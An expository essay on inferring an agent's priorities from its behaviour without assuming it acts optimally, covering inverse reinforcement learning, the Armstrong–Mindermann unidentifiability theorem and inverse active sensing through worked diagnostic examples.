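# Inferring an Agent's Priorities from Its Behaviour Without Assuming It Acts Optimally

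## What it means to infer priorities from behaviour

Inferring priorities from behaviour means using what an agent does to work out what it treats as important. The agent may be a person, an institution or a machine. Economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have built methods for this, most of which make the strong assumption that the agent picks the best action available, or would if not for random error. Real agents often fall short of that in systematic ways. A smaller body of work tries to infer priorities while weakening or dropping this assumption.

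Suppose a patient's symptoms fit two diseases, one mild and common, the other lethal and rare. The doctor orders a blood test, skips a scan that would distinguish them more reliably, and diagnoses the mild disease. These choices alone don't show that she cares more about saving money than about catching the lethal disease. She could have made the same choices because she underestimated the scan's accuracy, because her hospital's protocol reserves it for older patients, or because she never thought of it.

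*Inverse Active Sensing* (Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2020) turned this kind of situation into a formal problem. One would expect doctors to care much more about correctly diagnosing a lethal disease than a harmless one with similar symptoms. Jarrett and van der Schaar ask whether doctors do, and by how much. The answer matters in practice because the medical studies they cite report that some groups of patients get less rigorous diagnostic scrutiny than others, and that financial incentives skew which tests doctors prescribe.

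An acquisition, such as the blood test, is an observation that the agent chooses to make before it decides, usually at a cost. The doctor's belief is the probability she gives to each disease at a given moment, and every test result shifts it. Her policy is the rule, possibly random, that links her situation or beliefs to her next action, whether another test or the final diagnosis. A reward function, which economists call a utility function, is a numerical score of how good each outcome or action is for the agent. A priority is the relative importance to the agent of an outcome, an error, a cost or a piece of information, as implied by its choices.

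An observer sees only a sample from the policy, such as how many patients there were and how many were scanned. With enough cases, the observer can estimate the policy by counting. Inferring priorities from the policy is harder because it requires a theory of how priorities produce a policy.

### Weights, ranks and attention

"Priority" can mean a weight, a rank or a share of attention, and a method built to find one won't necessarily find another.

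A weight sets how much of one thing an agent will give up for another. Suppose one scan detects 90% of cases of the lethal disease and costs $1,000, while another detects 89% and costs $50. A doctor who weighs detection against money takes the cheaper scan unless an extra percentage point of detection is worth more than $950 to her. Priorities can also be ranked, with no trade-offs between them. A doctor who ranks detection above cost takes the more expensive scan, even at $10,000, because she considers cost only when two tests detect equally well. Jern, Lucas and Kemp, in *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, built both versions into models of how people judge one another's tastes. One model adds up the weighted features of each option, and the other compares options on the top-ranked feature and uses the next one only to break ties.

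A share of attention is the fraction of the doctor's time, or of her looks at the chart, that she gives to a piece of information. It is evidence about the information's importance, but it is a separate quantity. She might read the family history for two minutes without it changing anything she does, then glance once at an oxygen reading and act on it.

### Why description comes before advice

*Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, 1988) separates three kinds of analysis that are easily confused. Normative analysis is about how an ideal agent would decide, descriptive analysis is about how actual agents do decide, and prescriptive analysis is about how to help actual agents decide better. A normative model has to be an acceptable idealisation of rational choice, a descriptive model has to match the choices people make, and a prescriptive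 model has to improve people's decisions. An objection to a model in one role may therefore not apply to it in another. For example, people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This is a serious problem for a model that rules out such cycles if the model is meant to describe how people choose, but not if it is meant as a standard for how they should choose.

Inferring priorities is a descriptive task, and an experiment that Bell and his co-authors retell shows how hard priorities are to identify. McNeil and colleagues asked patients, graduate students and physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between two treatments. Of 100 people given treatment A, 90 live through it, 70 are alive after a year and 38 after five years. For treatment B the figures are 100, 79 and 26. Some subjects saw these numbers as survivors and others saw the same numbers as deaths. Subjects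 chose treatment B 37% of the time when they saw survivors and 61% of the time when they saw deaths.

Choosing B means accepting a lower chance of being alive in five years in exchange for no risk of dying during treatment. An observer who saw only the choices made under the mortality wording would conclude that most people prioritise near-term survival, while one who saw only the choices made under the survival wording would conclude the opposite. No single weight on near-term survival fits both groups unless the model of the chooser also accounts for how the question was worded.

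We need to describe behaviour before advising on it, because the right advice depends on why the behaviour falls short. If the doctor orders too few scans because she underrates their accuracy, somebody should show her the accuracy figures. If she already knows the figures but gives little weight to missing a rare disease, showing them to her won't help, and the conversation has to be about her aims. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) makes the general point that improving decisions first requires a quantitative account of current practice and of the imperfections that need correcting.

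Calling behaviour imperfect requires a normative model to compare it with. *Judgment and decision making* (Fischhoff, 2010) defines descriptive studies as examining behaviour "in terms comparable to the normative analyses". The mistake is to assume in advance that the agent's behaviour matches the normative model.

### Revealed preference and inverse reinforcement learning

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding the theory of consumer behaviour on observed choices, which *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory* (2006) describes as an attempt to dispense with the concept of utility. In this theory, a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the one she bought. But in 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proved that revealed preference theory is logically equivalent to ordinal utility theory, in which a consumer's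 utilities only rank bundles. WikiEducator's *Revealed Preference Theory*, drawing on Hal Varian's textbook, states that inferring preferences from purchases requires the consumer to always choose the most preferred bundle she can afford.

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to sequences of actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns high reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) reversed the problem and looked for the reward function "given observed, optimal behavior". They found that many different reward functions make the same policy optimal, and added rules of thumb for choosing among them.

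An observer may infer an agent's rewards, rather than simply copy its policy, because the rewards themselves may be what the observer wants to know, as Ramachandran and Amir point out in their Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning. Knowing the rewards can also help predict behaviour in new conditions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The rate had varied so little that past data could not show directly what a cut would do, and a copied policy would only have reproduced what people did under the old tax. Economists instead estimated what Danish car owners want from a car, assuming that they choose well, and simulated other tax rates. The simulations suggested that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel would leave most citizens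 better off, raise revenue and cut emissions.

Rawat and Rust survey inverse reinforcement learning and dynamic discrete choice, the branch of econometrics that also infers people's priorities from their behaviour. The two fields developed separately, but both assume that people act to maximise expected reward.

### Noisy optimality

Nobody chooses perfectly every time, and a model of perfect choice breaks on the first slip, because it gives that slip a probability of zero. The usual repair is noisy optimality, also known as Boltzmann rationality or the softmax rule. Better actions become exponentially more likely:

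P(action) ∝ exp(ρ × value of the action)

The probability of each action is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions. The number ρ sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. At ρ = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as ρ grows it gets closer to always choosing the best option.

Suppose the doctor can either order the scan or stop without it. Stopping has a value of 0. Ordering the scan subtracts 1 unit of value, but in one patient out of ten it catches a lethal disease that she would otherwise miss. If she puts a weight of 20 on avoiding such a miss, the scan is worth 20 × 0.1 − 1 = 1. With ρ = 1, she orders it with probability e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰), or about 73%. With ρ = 3, the probability is about 95%.

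An inverse model runs this calculation backwards. An analyst who sees 73 scans in 100 cases, and knows the scan's cost and accuracy, works out that the scan is worth about 1 to her, and from that recovers the weight of 20. But he has to assume a value for ρ. If he had assumed ρ = 2, the same 73 scans would have implied a value of about 0.5 and a weight of 15.

Analysts invert the model with Bayes' rule: they start from a prior over possible weights and favour those under which the observed choices were likely. People seem to do something similar intuitively. Jern and colleagues gave undergraduates 47 imaginary choices between bags of candy and asked them to sort the choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for one particular candy. The strongest evidence was a person taking that candy alone over a bag of four others. The inverse model's ranking differed from the average human ranking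 by 2.3 places on average, compared with 7.0 for a criterion that used only how surprising each choice was. This is good evidence about how people guess at preferences, but it doesn't show that their guesses are right.

The noise can represent the agent's own mistakes or, as in dynamic discrete choice, the observer's ignorance. In the second case, the agent always chooses optimally, but her choices look random to the observer because she acts on facts he can't see. Both interpretations give the same formula, and neither includes a systematic bias in the agent's choices.

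### Why systematic mistakes mislead the model

Under noisy optimality, the action an agent takes most often is always the one it values most. Its random mistakes average out, so more data brings the estimate of its priorities closer to the truth. Systematic mistakes, however, can lead an agent to take an action it values less most of the time.

Suppose the doctor's weight is still 20, but she wrongly believes that the scan catches an otherwise missed case in one patient out of fifty, when the true rate is one in ten. She then values the scan at 20 × 0.02 − 1 = −0.6 and orders it about 35% of the time. An analyst who assumes she knows the true rate would infer a weight of 4 from those choices, a fifth of her real weight. Ten thousand more cases would only make him more confident in that estimate, and his model would keep predicting her scans very well as long as her belief didn't change.

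*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model can accurately predict when that person will next smoke and still fail to identify what they value. Good prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model has identified someone's priorities.

Many people take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Hyperbolic discounting reproduces this pattern. In its simplest version, it divides a reward's value by one plus its delay in days. A person choosing a month ahead then values the $110 at about 3.4 and the $100 at about 3.2, so they prefer the $110. When the $100 is available now, they value it at 100 and the $110 at only 55, so they take the $100. Evans and his co-authors simulated an agent that may discount in this way as it walks to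 a place to eat. In three outings, it goes to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian cafe once. A model that allows only random error infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. Their model, which also allows for this kind of temptation, gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe.

That is not much better than a coin toss, and the figure rises as the analyst's prior gives less probability to high levels of random noise. Three outings can't settle the matter, but the example shows that they support opposite conclusions depending on which mistakes the analyst assumes the agent can make.

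### Three ways of not assuming optimality

Researchers who say that they don't assume optimality mean at least three different things.

Some researchers still fit an optimal or noisily optimal model but claim less for the result. Jarrett and van der Schaar, for example, ask what a doctor appears, in effect, to prioritise, without supposing that doctors consciously optimise anything. This effective priority is the weight that best describes the behaviour as if the agent were pursuing it, whatever process produced the behaviour. Bell and colleagues recall a theorem that supports this "as if" reading, which says that anyone who compares actions consistently must behave as if she were calculating with probabilities and utilities. They also warn that real people do not naturally act so coherently, and that one usually can't discover their utilities from their past behaviour, because it is a "Platonic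 myth" that these utilities already exist, waiting to be uncovered. For an inconsistent agent, then, an effective priority is a best fit without the theorem's guarantee.

Others include deviations from optimal behaviour in the model. They specify a planner, which maps an agent's reward function and other characteristics to its behaviour, and allow for false beliefs, impatience or limited capacity. Then they infer the biases together with the priorities, as Evans and his co-authors did. Jarrett and colleagues argue that the vast majority of earlier work assumed ideal or nearly ideal agents, which left only a single utility function to infer and no way to ask about an agent's particular biases. Even with the richer model, the analyst must still fix some part of it by assumption, because too many pairings of priorities and biases are compatible with the same behaviour.

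A third group gives up the reward function and describes the rule the agent follows, or the information it looks at, without claiming that the agent maximises anything. Imitation learning, which trains a program to copy recorded actions, doesn't assume optimality either, though the resulting program may not describe the behaviour in a form a person can read. Giving up the reward function means losing the kind of forecast the Danish study made. Rawat and Rust note that models without preferences can predict the effects of some changes if there was enough variation in the past, but can't be used to assess whether a change leaves people better or worse off.

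Each group could give a different report on the doctor who orders 35 scans in 100 cases. An "as if" analyst, who assumes she knows the scan's true accuracy, reports an effective weight of 4. An analyst with some independent evidence of her beliefs reports a weight of 20 and a mistaken belief about the scan's accuracy. An analyst looking for rules might find that she scans only patients over 60, and all of them, and that they make up 35% of her patients. The totals fit all three reports, but showing her the scan's true accuracy might help distinguish them. Her rate should then climb towards 73% if the mistaken belief was the cause, and stay at 35% if she was following the age rule. An analyst who treated the effective weight of 4 as a fact about her values would also expect no change, because he had assumed she already knew the accuracy.

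## Why behaviour alone does not settle an agent's priorities

A doctor sees patients who are equally likely to be ill or healthy. She has a test that gives the right result 70% of the time, and she can repeat it as often as she likes before diagnosing. She loses 1 unit of value for each test, gains 10 for a correct diagnosis and loses 36 for a wrong one. Testing takes time, so she multiplies the value of whatever comes one test later by a discount factor of 0.95. Jarrett and colleagues used these payoffs for a simulated diagnosis task.

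A positive and a negative result cancel out, so her belief depends only on the difference between the number of positive and negative results. If the difference is two, the favoured diagnosis is correct with probability 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 0.845. If the difference is three, the probability is 0.927.

To find the best rule, we compare the value of diagnosing now with the value of testing once more and then deciding as well as possible. At a lead of two, diagnosing is worth 0.845 × 10 − 0.155 × 36, or about 2.9. Another test extends the lead to three with probability 0.638 and cuts it to one with probability 0.362. Her position is worth 6.64 at a lead of three and 0.62 at a lead of one, so the extra test is worth

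−1 + 0.95 × (0.638 × 6.64 + 0.362 × 0.62) ≈ 3.2

and she should run it. At a lead of three, diagnosing is worth 6.6 and testing only 5.4, so she should stop. This takes her about 6.4 tests per patient on average, whereas stopping at a lead of two would take about 3.4.

### Three doctors who act alike

Suppose an observer watches three doctors who all stop at a lead of two. Dr Allen loses only 26 from a wrong diagnosis. Dr Brook loses 36, but each test costs her 1.5. Dr Cole has the same payoffs as the optimal doctor but believes the test is 80% accurate, so at a lead of two she is 94% sure of her diagnosis. Each does the best she can, given her payoffs and beliefs.

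| Doctor | Loss from an error | Cost of a test | Accuracy she assumes | Value of diagnosing at a lead of two | Value of testing once more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal doctor | 36 | 1 | 70% | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Allen | 26 | 1 | 70% | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Brook | 36 | 1.5 | 70% | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Cole | 36 | 1 | 80% | 7.3 | 6.8 |

Given the same results, Allen, Brook and Cole order the same tests, stop testing at the same point and make the same diagnoses. We could not tell them apart by watching them diagnose a million more patients of the same kind.

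Other observations would tell the three doctors apart. If the hospital shows them the test's true accuracy, Cole should start waiting for a lead of three, while Allen and Brook carry on as before. If the hospital adds 1.2 to the cost of each test, Allen should start diagnosing after a single result, because she has less to lose from an error, while Brook and Cole should still wait for a lead of two. The observer could also ask each doctor how sure she is when she stops. Cole would answer 94% and the others about 85%.

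These experiments work only if the observer is right about how each doctor turns her aims and beliefs into actions. Dr Dunn learned in medical school to stop at a lead of two and has never reconsidered it. She would not respond to the accuracy figures or the higher cost, so she would look exactly like Brook. If the cost of a test were cut by 0.5, Brook would wait for a lead of three, while Dunn would still stop at two. But a doctor whose habit also included waiting longer when tests cost less would match Brook there too.

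### A planner for every reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turned this worry into a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They assume that the observer already knows the agent's environment and what the agent would do in every situation (its policy), so the observer has nothing more to learn from watching it act.

They then describe the agent as a pair made up of a planner p and a reward function R. The reward function scores every action in every state between −1 and 1. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π, and the observer's task is to pick the right pair from the compatible ones.

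By Theorem 1, for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Dunn's habit of stopping at a lead of two is compatible with wanting correct diagnoses, wanting wrong ones, or not caring which.

Nobody thinks that people are built like this planner, but it fits the evidence perfectly, so the observer can reject it only because of something he already believes about agents.

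Armstrong and Mindermann describe three compatible pairs that they call degenerate:

- The indifferent planner, which ignores its reward function and always returns π, with a reward of zero for everything. The doctor wants nothing and acts by reflex.
- The greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. The doctor wants only to do exactly what she does.
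- The same pair with both signs reversed. The doctor hates doing what she does, and always does what she hates most.

For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with each reward function R what p does with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. For example, perhaps the sensible account of a doctor is that she tries to diagnose correctly and is a little impatient. Her behaviour fits equally well with an account on which she tries to misdiagnose her patients and is very bad at it.

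This matters most to a helper who wants to act on the agent's behalf. A policy's regret is how far its value falls short of the best policy's, measured by the agent's reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever policy the helper follows, its regret is at least half the worst possible regret under some reward function. Suppose the helper makes a single choice between two actions, each worth between −1 and 1. The worst possible regret is 2, which occurs when the helper takes an action worth −1 and the other was worth 1. Choosing by coin toss reduces the worst-case expected regret to 1, the lowest any policy can achieve.

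The bound covers only the worst case. A helper who has reason to think the perverse reward functions are improbable can expect to do much better, but by Theorem 1 he can't get that reason from behaviour. Everitt and colleagues had already proved the bound, as one reviewer pointed out in the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018). The reviewer advised Armstrong and Mindermann to put more emphasis on their argument about simplicity.

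### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity does not rule out the perverse planners. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

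1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy by running the planner on the reward function. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build the degenerate pairs from it with a few lines of code. They are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
3. Reversing both signs also takes very little code. Every sensible pair therefore has an opposite of about the same complexity.
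4. A sensible pair, meaning one that agrees with people's judgements about where the agent is rational and where it is biased, is much more complex than the degenerate pairs.

Steps 1 to 3 follow if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Step 4 is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann say. They support it by arguing that a sensible pair has to contain a lot of detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to get the size of every such bias right. A degenerate pair contains none of this detail, because its agent is either never wrong or always as wrong as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what is rational and change their own minds about it. Philosophers and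 economists have long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to aims, but no one has found one.

These points show that a sensible pair is complex, but that doesn't quite establish step 4, because human behaviour is enormously complex too. If that behaviour comes from aims combined with limits and biases, the shortest program that reproduces it might represent all three. The sensible pair would then be among the simplest, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann could answer that a program can reproduce behaviour without marking which of its parts are aims and which are biases, and that marking them takes extra information. That seems plausible, but nobody has proved it. One NeurIPS reviewer called the assumption behind this step unjustified, but raised the paper's score after reading the reply. Another complained that the paper made strong claims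 about people without any experiment on them.

The sign reversal in step 3 doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible pair were the simplest of all, its opposite would be almost as simple. The size of the difference matters because the usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit of program. Ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less probable. Armstrong and Mindermann leave it to intuition how small the difference has to be. The sensible pair may not even be the shorter of the two, since that could depend on whether "maximise" or "minimise" is shorter to write in the programming language.

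Armstrong and Mindermann concede that these results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair needs a very long program. Program lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. So the results hold only for "reasonable" languages, and what makes a language reasonable is an open problem. I don't think this helps the observer, because a language chosen to give the sensible pair a short program already has the answer he was looking for built into it.

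Other measures of complexity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs does not rule out the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function favours the pair with zero reward, and limiting only the complexity of the planner favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a pair that used the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy planner in the rest could still meet that requirement.

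### How people read one another anyway

People routinely work out what others want and often agree about it, which would be odd if the theorem made the task impossible. For example, the undergraduates who ranked choices between bags of candy did it without difficulty.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too, so people must be relying on something besides behaviour and simplicity, which the two call normative assumptions. These are shared beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Sharing them explains why people agree, but doesn't show that they are right. People don't always agree, either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

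Evidence about how an agent reaches its decisions can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a strong hand. She may want to win his money, having judged from her cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, having judged from his confident play that he has the better hand. These reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. An observer who could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner could tell which she wanted. The observer would still have to know which part of her thinking represented the cards and which represented Bob, and that is much harder to work out in a brain than in a program with descriptive variable names.

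### What more environments can settle

An observer who assumes a particular planner can learn a lot from experiments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied an agent that always acts optimally and separated two kinds of ambiguity about its rewards.

Representational ambiguity arises because adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, does not change how an optimal agent behaves in any environment. No experiment can remove this ambiguity, but it is harmless. Experimental ambiguity arises when two reward functions differ by more than such a shift or rescaling but lead to the same optimal behaviour in the environments observed so far.

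Amin and Singh illustrate experimental ambiguity with a maze in which an agent takes the shortest path to square x from every starting point. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, a little. Its behaviour after the walls are rearranged shows that it does value y. In another arrangement, it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, so the observer can infer something about how much more it values x.

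If the experimenter can arrange the environment freely, a simple procedure recovers the whole reward function, apart from its units. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs. For every other state, he then offers a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. He worsens the odds if the agent takes the gamble and improves them if it stays. Each round halves the range in which the state's value can lie, so seven rounds narrow it to less than a hundredth of the distance between worst and best. He can do this for all the states at once.

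Few experimenters have that much control, but even moving a maze's walls helps. Amin and Singh simulated mazes of 100 squares in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Their best estimate from any single maze was off by more than 5 for at least one square.

Later work needs fewer environments under somewhat different assumptions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two environments are typically enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly concludes that observing at least two experts who share a reward function in sufficiently different environments can determine that function up to an added constant.

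All of these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Without that assumption, observing the agent in new environments may not help, because one can define a planner that returns whatever the agent does in each of them. The added cost of 1.2 distinguishes Allen from Brook, as a new maze would, but no list of such experiments distinguishes Brook from every possible habit.

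### Learning the planner from data

Perhaps the observer could learn the planner instead of assuming it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with simulated agents in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Because of the theorem, they still needed some assumptions. They assumed that an agent plans the same way across similar tasks, and then added one of two further assumptions: either the observer knows the agent's rewards in some of the tasks, or the agent is close to optimal.

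Shah and colleagues simulated agents moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. One agent planned optimally. Of the other five, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it, one was underconfident about this, and two were prone to temptation by nearby rewards, which only one of them foresaw. Each of the six also had a noisy version, making twelve in all. Shah and colleagues used a neural network as a model of the planner, adjusted it until it reproduced an agent's behaviour, and searched for the rewards that made it do so.

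They scored each method by planning optimally for the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the maximum true reward this earned. They also tested how well each method predicted the agent's moves in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. These are the averages over the twelve agents:

| Method | Share of the maximum true reward | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0% | 58.8% |
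| Assume the agent is noisily optimal | 79.7% | 59.4% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 60.0% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 61.2% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% | 69.1% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. Without the push towards optimality, the method predicted behaviour better than any of the others, even in grids it had not seen, but the rewards it inferred were nearly worthless. It scored 2.6% for each of the twelve agents, which suggests that its inferred rewards had little to do with what the agents wanted.

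Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues concluded that the neural network's inaccuracy lowered performance by more than learning raised it. On the optimal agent, an exact planner used in place of the network scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the planner learned from known rewards. The full results are more favourable to learning, since the exact planner averaged only 71.9% over all twelve agents because it scored below 9% on two of the noisy ones. The task also made rewards easier to infer, because an agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, however oddly it gets there. No people took part, so the experiment can't show whether human biases stay the same from one task to the next, as the method requires.

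Shah and colleagues recommend a middle course that combines learning from data with what psychologists already know about human biases. In inverse decision modelling, which takes this approach, the analyst specifies the form of the planner and estimates some of its parameters from the data.

### Agents that are still learning

An agent may also act suboptimally because it is still learning what it likes or what works. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can infer from watching such an agent learn, seeing its actions but not its rewards.

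They first consider a no-regret learner, whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero. In the simplest case, regret is the total the learner would have earned by repeating the single best action, minus the total it actually earned. The observer can easily find the learner's best action by guessing each time that it is whatever the learner did last. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total loss from acting on those guesses is at most 1 more than the learner's regret.

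In general, an observer can infer only which action a learner prefers. Suppose the learner takes the same action in every round. It has no regret if that action is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing, and it also has no regret if all the actions are worth the same. The observer sees identical behaviour in both cases, so any guess he makes will be far from the truth in at least one case, however many rounds he watches. When the state changes from round to round, he can likewise infer only the preferred action in each state.

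A trainee doctor tries a blood test, a scan and a biopsy, and settles on the blood test. Her choice doesn't show whether she thinks the scan is nearly as good or useless, which the hospital would want to know if it ran out of blood tests. This ambiguity arises even if she plans in an ordinary way. Amin and Singh's experiments can reduce this kind of ambiguity, since taking the blood test away would show what she chooses next.

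Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a better result for a learner that becomes noisily optimal. Such a learner takes worse actions less often, so its mistakes carry information about the options it values less. The observer can infer the learner's priorities from how often it has taken each action, and its early errors matter less as the record grows. If the learner's estimates improve fast enough, the observer's average error also shrinks towards zero. But this requires the learner's estimates to converge on the truth, so Cole, who never finds out how accurate her test is, would mislead the observer indefinitely.

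### Whether the theorem touches an "as if" claim

An analyst must specify a planner to state an effective priority. Suppose he assumes that a doctor plans optimally, knows that a test is 70% accurate, loses 1 unit of utility for each test and gains 10 for a correct diagnosis. If she stops testing once one diagnosis leads by two results, she behaves as if she would lose between 10.8 and 31.9 units for a wrong diagnosis. If he instead assumes that she believes the test is 80% accurate, the range is 8.8 to 49.2.

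Both statements are true of Allen, Brook and Cole, although Brook and Cole actually lose 36 by an error, and 36 is outside the first range. The statements don't contradict each other, because neither is about what goes on in a doctor's head. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to them, because it concerns an observer who has to find the planner and the reward function together, and an "as if" analyst has fixed the planner before he starts.

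The drawback of this protection is that the greedy planner, with a reward for doing whatever the policy does, also gives a true but empty "as if" description. The analyst therefore needs a reason to prefer his own planner, such as that it sums up behaviour in many situations with a few numbers. He can check that against behaviour, but the experiment by Shah and colleagues showed that a model can predict well in new situations while its rewards mean almost nothing.

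Comparisons between agents need the same care. If the doctors at one hospital stop at a lead of two and those at another wait for three, an analyst who applies the same planner to both will report a lower effective loss from errors at the first. That fairly describes how the doctors act, but to conclude that the first group cares less about errors, the analyst must also assume that both groups hold the same beliefs about the test and bear the same costs.

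Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies in full once someone uses the inferred priority to help an agent get what it wants, or to blame it for wanting the wrong thing. Even then, they don't assume that the agent has a true reward function. They call a pair of planner and reward function reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality, so someone who thinks, as Bell and colleagues do, that people have no ready-made utilities can still accept the result. But a supervisor who treats Cole's effective loss of at most 31.9 as a fact about her values misjudges her, because Cole takes wrong diagnoses as seriously as the optimal doctor does.

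## Priorities read from the tests an agent orders

The doctors in the last section could only repeat one test or stop. Real doctors also choose between tests, and their patients can get worse while waiting for a result. Active sensing is the problem of how best to decide which test to run next, when to stop and what to conclude. Jarrett and van der Schaar proposed inverse active sensing, a method for inferring an agent's apparent priorities from these choices.

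### The decision problem

The agent must find out which of several hypotheses is true, such as which disease a patient has. It starts with a probability for each hypothesis and can run tests of known price and accuracy. A random deadline, such as a medical complication, ends the episode if it comes before the diagnosis. The risk of this depends on both the test and the disease. Recruiters have a similar problem, because a gruelling aptitude test may reveal more about the candidates but also make more of them drop out.

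Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of having a lethal disease and an 80% chance of having a mild one. The doctor can diagnose at once, or first order either a blood test or a scan. Whichever disease the patient has, the blood test is right 75% of the time and the scan 90%. But the scan takes longer, and 25% of patients with the lethal disease and 5% of those with the mild one develop a complication while waiting for it. For the blood test, the figures are 5% and 1%.

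The doctor learns from the wait for the scan as well as from its result. Patients with the lethal disease are more likely to have a complication during the wait, so if none occurs, the probability of that disease falls from 20% to 16.5%. A positive scan then raises it to 64%. The usual form of Bayes' rule for test results leaves out the wait, so Jarrett and van der Schaar derived a version that includes it.

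The agent's loss from an episode has three parts:

loss = a(disease), if the diagnosis is wrong
  + b(disease), if the deadline comes first
  + c(test) × price(test), added up over the tests it ran

Here "disease" means the one the patient actually has. The weights a, b and c are the priorities that the method tries to recover.

- The accuracy weight a is how much a wrong diagnosis matters. If it is 30 for the lethal disease and 10 for the mild one, misdiagnosing one lethal case is as bad as misdiagnosing three mild ones.
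- The deadline weight b is how much it matters to reach a diagnosis in time. It is often at least as large as a, since having no diagnosis when the complication arrives is usually no better than having a wrong one.
- The cost weight c is how much the agent minds each dollar it spends on a test. If c is lower for one test than for another, the agent favours the first test for some reason other than its price, accuracy or risk.

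As before, only the ratios between the weights affect what an optimal agent does.

### Trading information against time

Let the doctor's accuracy weights be 30 and 10, as above, and her deadline weights 40 for the lethal disease and 10 for the mild one. After weighting, the blood test costs her 0.2 and the scan 1. If she can order only one test before diagnosing, her expected losses are:

| | Diagnose now | Blood test first | Scan first |
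|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | 6.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Missed deadline | 0 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Cost of the test | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Total | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.6 |

She should order the blood test, even though the scan is more accurate. If her deadline weight for the lethal disease were 20 instead of 40, the totals would be 3.9 for the blood test and 3.6 for the scan, and she should order the scan. Her choice of test is therefore evidence about her priorities.

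Jarrett and van der Schaar describe this trade-off in terms of "surprise" and "suspense", which they adapt from earlier work. The surprise of a test is how much it should reduce the agent's expected loss from error, counting only results that arrive in time. For the doctor, it is 4.8 for the scan and 2.6 for the blood test. Suspense is the probability of finishing the test before the deadline, giving more weight to the diseases for which missing the deadline matters most. It is 0.85 for the scan and 0.97 for the blood test. Jarrett and van der Schaar prove that the optimal test maximises a quantity that rises with both, minus the cost of the test.

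In the full problem, the doctor can order more tests after the first, so the value of a test includes what it allows her to do next. The usual way to calculate this is dynamic programming, which starts with a guess at the expected loss from each possible belief and repeatedly improves the guess by looking one step ahead, until it stops changing. Because every episode must end by the deadline, this process reaches the same answer from any starting guess.

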